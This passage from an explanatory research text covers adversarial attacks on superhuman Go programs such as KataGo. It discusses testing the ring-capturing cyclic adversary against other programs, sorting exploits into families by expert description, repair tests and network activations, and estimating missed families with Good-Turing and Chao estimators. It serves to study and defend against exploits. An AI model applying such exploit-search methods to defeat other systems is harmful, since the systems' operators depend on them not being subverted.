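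These positions suggest that people can find variants quickly once they know the family. Not all of the positions are proven exploits, since an opponent would still have to create them in a real game, as the researcher acknowledges. They all involve rings, so they do not add a new family.

### Testing the adversary on other programs

A weakness in one program may also exist in others, so researchers can try a successful adversary on a victim it has never faced. Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic adversary this way against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, running both programs at settings that beat a superhuman version of KataGo more often than not. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. The samples are small, so the true rates could be anywhere from about 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and 1% to 8% for ELF OpenGo.

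These rates would be impressive for an ordinary player. The researchers calculated that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would be among the 250 best players in the world. The adversary, however, is a weak player in general, and it is clear from the games that it won them by capturing rings.

The low rates are weak evidence of how vulnerable the two programs are, because the adversary predicted their moves with KataGo's network. Pelrine, who could adapt to his opponent, won two-thirds of his games against Leela Zero, which used only about a tenth as many visits in that match. Wu also tried ring positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. He thinks an adversary trained directly against one of the other programs would probably win far more often.

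A developer could therefore begin testing a new program with exploits that worked on similar ones. The test would take a few hundred games, and a win would show that the program shares the weakness. Losses would be much weaker evidence that it does not. If the adversary had played only 20 games against Leela Zero, for example, it would have had about a 29% chance of losing them all, and the researchers might have concluded that the program was safe.

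## Sorting exploits into families and estimating how many remain

To measure a search's coverage, a researcher needs to know how many exploit families the search found and how many it missed. Counting the families found requires a rule for when two exploits depend on the same mistake, and different rules can give very different counts. Nobody can count the missed families directly, but ecologists and software testers have ways to estimate how many categories they have not yet seen.

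### Describing the mistake

Experts usually sort exploits by studying the games and describing what the victim did wrong. Asking what advice would have prevented the loss helps. Against most of the ring attacks in Go, the victim should capture the adversary's group inside the ring before it loses the ring. Against the gift exploit, the victim should not offer the two stones. Because the advice differs, the two kinds of exploit probably rely on different mistakes.

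The atari adversary is harder to place. It captures a ring, and Tseng and colleagues class its attack as cyclic. But to stop it, they advise the victim to avoid filling its own last liberty. Similar advice would often have stopped an earlier exploit, which the original cyclic adversary used before it switched to rings. Most of the groups captured by that exploit were not rings. An expert sorting by the shape of the captured group would put the atari adversary with the ring attacks, while one sorting by the losing move might put it with the earlier exploit.

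The sorting can also depend on an unproven explanation. According to Wang and colleagues, Wu suspects that KataGo's network passes information around a ring of stones without detecting when it returns to a point already counted. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. If he is right, only rings cause this mistake, but if the network misjudges the liberties of large groups more generally, the ring attacks and the earlier exploit could belong to one family.

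Tseng and colleagues also compared the ring attacks more mechanically. They took positions in which each adversary was capturing a ring, rotated and reflected the boards to line up the rings, and mapped how often each point belonged to the ring. The stall adversary started from the original cyclic adversary, and their maps look much alike. Maps like these help tell variants apart, but rings of different shapes can exploit the same mistake.

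Kellin Pelrine analysed the games for both teams, so the published families rest largely on one expert's judgement. A second expert could sort the same games without knowing which adversary played them, which would show how far the two agree.

### Testing whether one repair stops both exploits

Another test puts two exploits in the same family if a repair for one also stops the other. Researchers can apply it without explaining the mistake. The rule against early passing stopped the passing adversary but not the cyclic one, so by this test their exploits belong to separate families.

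The nine rounds of attack and repair allow many more comparisons. Tseng and colleagues played every adversary against every victim, with the victims at 4, 16, 256 and 4,096 visits, and tabulated the win rates. With at least 16 visits, a repaired victim usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. The next adversary could usually beat that victim, at least when the victim used few visits. Under a strict reading of the table, the original cyclic adversary and its nine successors could fall into as many as ten families, where the expert sees one.

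However, each victim's training data included games against all the earlier adversaries, so the table can't show whether training against the eighth adversary alone would have stopped the first. A cleaner test would be to train a separate copy of the original victim against each adversary, then play every adversary against every copy.

When a repair fails to stop a new attack, the attack may exploit a different mistake, or the victim may have learned to handle only the shapes it saw in training. The continuous adversary provides some evidence for the second explanation. None of the nine repaired victims had trained against it, yet they became steadily better at stopping it over the first four rounds, and it won only 5% of games against the ninth. Training on some ring attacks gave partial protection against another, which suggests that these attacks all exploit the same mistake.

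A low win rate can also reflect a specialised adversary. The ninth adversary and the atari adversary both capture rings, and both trained against the ninth victim. When Tseng and colleagues tested them against KataGo's December 2023 network at 256 visits, the ninth adversary won 66% of games and the atari adversary won 4%. The network clearly had a weakness involving rings, but someone who tested only the atari adversary could have missed it. Training each adversary further against each victim would make the comparison fairer, but it would take much more compute than playing a match.

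Training the December 2023 network on cyclic positions stopped neither the gift adversary nor a new ring attack. The repair test therefore separates gift attacks from ring attacks, but it is strict enough to separate some ring attacks from each other too.

### Looking inside the victim's network

Two exploits might also belong to the same family if they disturb the same parts of the victim's network. Wang and colleagues took a first step towards such a test by studying *activations*, the numbers a network computes while it processes a position. In KataGo's original 2022 network, each main layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board.

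They compared activations within their pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. In layer 25 the activations were fairly similar, but in layer 26 two or three channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out in a position built by hand, in one from a human's game against KataGo and in one based on the adversary's play. The difference was fainter when the ring was safe anyway. It disappeared in a control pair, where the ring was already broken and moving the stone did not affect it.

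Wang and colleagues also compared the original network with a later version trained on cyclic positions. When both processed the same ring, their activations differed in the channels that also changed when the ring was broken, and in much the same way. This training therefore seems to have changed the part of the network that responds to rings.

The mistake may begin before these channels. The two versions already differed noticeably by around layer 21, and Wang and colleagues say that layer 26 may only be where the effect is strongest. They also did not change the channels directly to see whether the network's evaluation improved. A researcher could test this by copying the activations from the broken ring into the same channels for the complete ring. If the network then judged the complete ring correctly, the channels would be part of the cause.

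The analysis covered only positions related to rings, so it can't yet sort exploits into families. Sorting them would require similar pairs of positions for other exploits, such as a gift position in which the superko rule forbids the recapture and a nearly identical one in which it does not. Researchers would also have to find the relevant channels again in each new network design, because channels in differently built networks do not correspond.

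### When the rules disagree

Applied to the Go results of both teams, the three rules give these answers:

| Exploits | Expert's description | Does one repair stop both? | Same parts of the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing and rings | Different mistakes | No | Not compared |
| Gifts and rings | Different mistakes | No | Not compared |
| Successive ring attacks | Same mistake | Usually not | Not compared |
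| The exploit before rings, and rings | Unclear | Not tested | Not compared |

The best rule depends on what the count is for. A developer who wants to know how many more repairs the victim needs should count by repairs, because the victim can still lose to each ring attack that survives. Someone who wants to know how many kinds of mistake the victim makes should rely on the expert's description, supported by network analysis where possible. Either way, the researcher should choose the rule before sorting the results, because the choice can greatly change the estimates below.

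### The chance of missing a rare family

Suppose each run of a search has a probability $p$ of finding a certain family, and the runs are independent. The chance that $m$ runs all miss it is

$$(1-p)^m$$

If $p$ is 2%, 20 runs miss the family 67% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it requires 149 runs.

| Chance that one run finds the family | Chance that 20 runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
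|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

For rare families, the number of runs needed is roughly $3/p$. The runs must attack the same victim with the same procedure and differ only by chance, for example in their random seeds. The nine rounds of attack and repair therefore do not count as nine runs.

### Estimating what repeated runs have missed

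In practice nobody knows $p$ for a family that no run has found. The same problem comes up in many fields. In *Estimating the Number of Species*, Bunge and Fitzpatrick mention biologists counting species, linguists estimating an author's vocabulary, and coin experts estimating how many dies a mint used for an ancient coin.

A simple and widely used answer comes from Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, who credits the main formula to Alan Turing. Suppose an ecologist catches $N$ animals at random, and $n_1$ species appear exactly once in the catch. The chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is then approximately

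$$\frac{n_1}{N}$$

For exploits, each run is an animal and each family is a species. To see why the formula works, let $p_i$ be the chance that a run finds family $i$. On average, the share of runs that are the only one to find their family is

$$\frac{\text{E}[n_1]}{N} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

Each term on the right is the chance that $N-1$ runs miss a family and one further run finds it. The number of families found only once therefore indicates how often runs are still finding new ones.

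Suppose 30 runs find family A 25 times, family B three times, and families C and D once each. Two families appeared once, so the estimated chance that the next run finds a new family is 2/30, or about 7%. At that rate, finding another family should take about 15 more runs on average. Good warns that the method works better when $n_1$ is large, and here it is only two. Treating $n_1$ as a random count gives a rough 95% range of 1% to 24% for the chance of finding a new family on the next run.

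The 7% is the combined chance of finding any of the missing families. It could come from one family that 7% of runs would find or from 70 families that each have a 0.1% chance. The statistician Anne Chao developed a way to estimate the smallest likely number. As *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (2017) recounts, she published a lower bound for the number of classes in 1984 and a related one for the size of animal populations in 1987. If $n_2$ families appeared exactly twice, the number of unseen families $n_0$ is, on average, at least about

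$$n_0 \geq \frac{n_1^2}{2n_2}$$

The idea is that many families seen once and few seen twice suggest that many others are just as rare and have not appeared yet. The formula fails in the example because no family appeared twice. A common bias-corrected version avoids dividing by zero and estimates the total from the number of families found, $S$:

$$S + \frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{n_1(n_1-1)}{2(n_2+1)} = 4 + \frac{29}{30}\cdot\frac{2 \times 1}{2 \times 1} \approx 5$$

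The search has therefore found four of an estimated five families, or 80%. Five is an estimate of the minimum number of families, so the true coverage could easily be lower.

The estimates depend heavily on the sorting rule. Suppose family A consists of ring attacks, and the repair test splits its 25 runs into a group of 12, a group of eight and five attacks that appeared once each. The same runs now form ten families, seven of which appeared once. The chance of finding a new family rises to 23%, and the estimated total rises from five to about 30.

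A run that finds no exploit should still count towards $N$, because leaving out failures would overstate how often the search finds something new. A single run can find more than one family, as the cyclic search did if its earlier exploit counts separately. In that case, $n_1/N$ estimates the average number of new families in the next run.

If all 30 runs find family A, no family has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of finding a new family is zero. That estimate is overconfident, because 30 runs would still all return A about 5% of the time if each had a 9.5% chance of finding a different family. At 95% confidence, the chance of finding a new family could be nearly 10%.

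### How the estimates work in software testing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to *fuzzing*, which tests a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The "species" can be the different paths inputs take through the program's code. In one test, a fuzzer called AFL ran an image-processing library on 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours. It found 4,944 paths, of which 447 appeared once and 70 twice. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million.

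An input that crashes the program in a new way counts as a new species, so the chance of finding a new species is also an upper limit on the chance of finding such a crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes the same point about tests that have found no errors.

After 12 hours, Chao's formula gave an estimated total of about 6,370 paths. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 and the formula's estimate was 5,408, so the first estimate was probably about 18% too high. The formulas assume independent random samples, but AFL creates new inputs by changing earlier ones that reached something new. Even so, Böhme found in tests on six programs that the estimates generally improved as more inputs came in.

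An exploit search with separate random seeds fits the assumption of independence better than the fuzzer AFL does. But a fuzzer can sort millions of inputs automatically, while an expert has to sort the handful of adversaries from a Go search by hand.

### Families that the search cannot reach

All of these figures describe what the same procedure would find if someone kept repeating it. Böhme notes that statistical claims about a fuzzer hold only for the inputs it can generate. Similarly, a family that an exploit search cannot reach adds nothing to $n_1$, however many runs there are.

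Such an estimate could be misleading for KataGo's original network, which had both the passing exploit and the cyclic weakness. The passing exploit was so easy to reach that 30 repeats of the first search might all have found it. The researcher would then estimate that there was only one family, and might conclude that at most about 10% of further runs would find anything else.

Even among the families a search can reach, the data don't put an upper limit on the number still missing. Suppose the victim in the 30-run example had 1,000 more families, each with a one-in-a-million chance of turning up in a run. The 30 runs would have a 97% chance of finding none of them. Efron and Thisted (1976) faced the same problem when they estimated how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His works contain 31,534 different words, and they calculated that he knew at least about 35,000 more but could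 not set an upper limit.

To look for families that one search procedure can't reach, a researcher has to use a different procedure. With a budget for 30 runs, they could use 15 random starts and 15 warm starts, and estimate the chance of finding a new family separately for each. If the warm starts kept finding families that never appeared from random starts, a low estimate for the random starts would be weak evidence that the victim has few families left to find.

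### The cost of enough runs

The number of runs needed is a serious obstacle in Go. If each run took as much computation as the search that found the cyclic exploit, 149 runs would take about 331,000 GPU-days, or 15 times the computation used to train the victim. Even 30 runs would take about three times the victim's training computation. If each run took only as much as the search that found the passing exploit, 149 runs would take about 3,000 GPU-days, but they would reveal only the exploits that this shorter search can find.

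In 1953, Good listed chess openings among the possible uses of his method, though he meant the variety of openings people play. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues report no such estimates for exploits in Go. Their adversaries would not make a suitable sample because they attacked different victims with different settings, and many started from one another's weights.

Simulated robots would be a more practical place to begin. The first attack on the robot runner took around eight hours on four processor cores, so 149 four-core machines could complete 149 runs overnight. The original experiments used five seeds for each victim. If each run has a 2% chance of finding a particular family, five runs would miss it 90% of the time. Researchers could sort the resulting adversaries by watching how the runner falls and by repeating the masking test.
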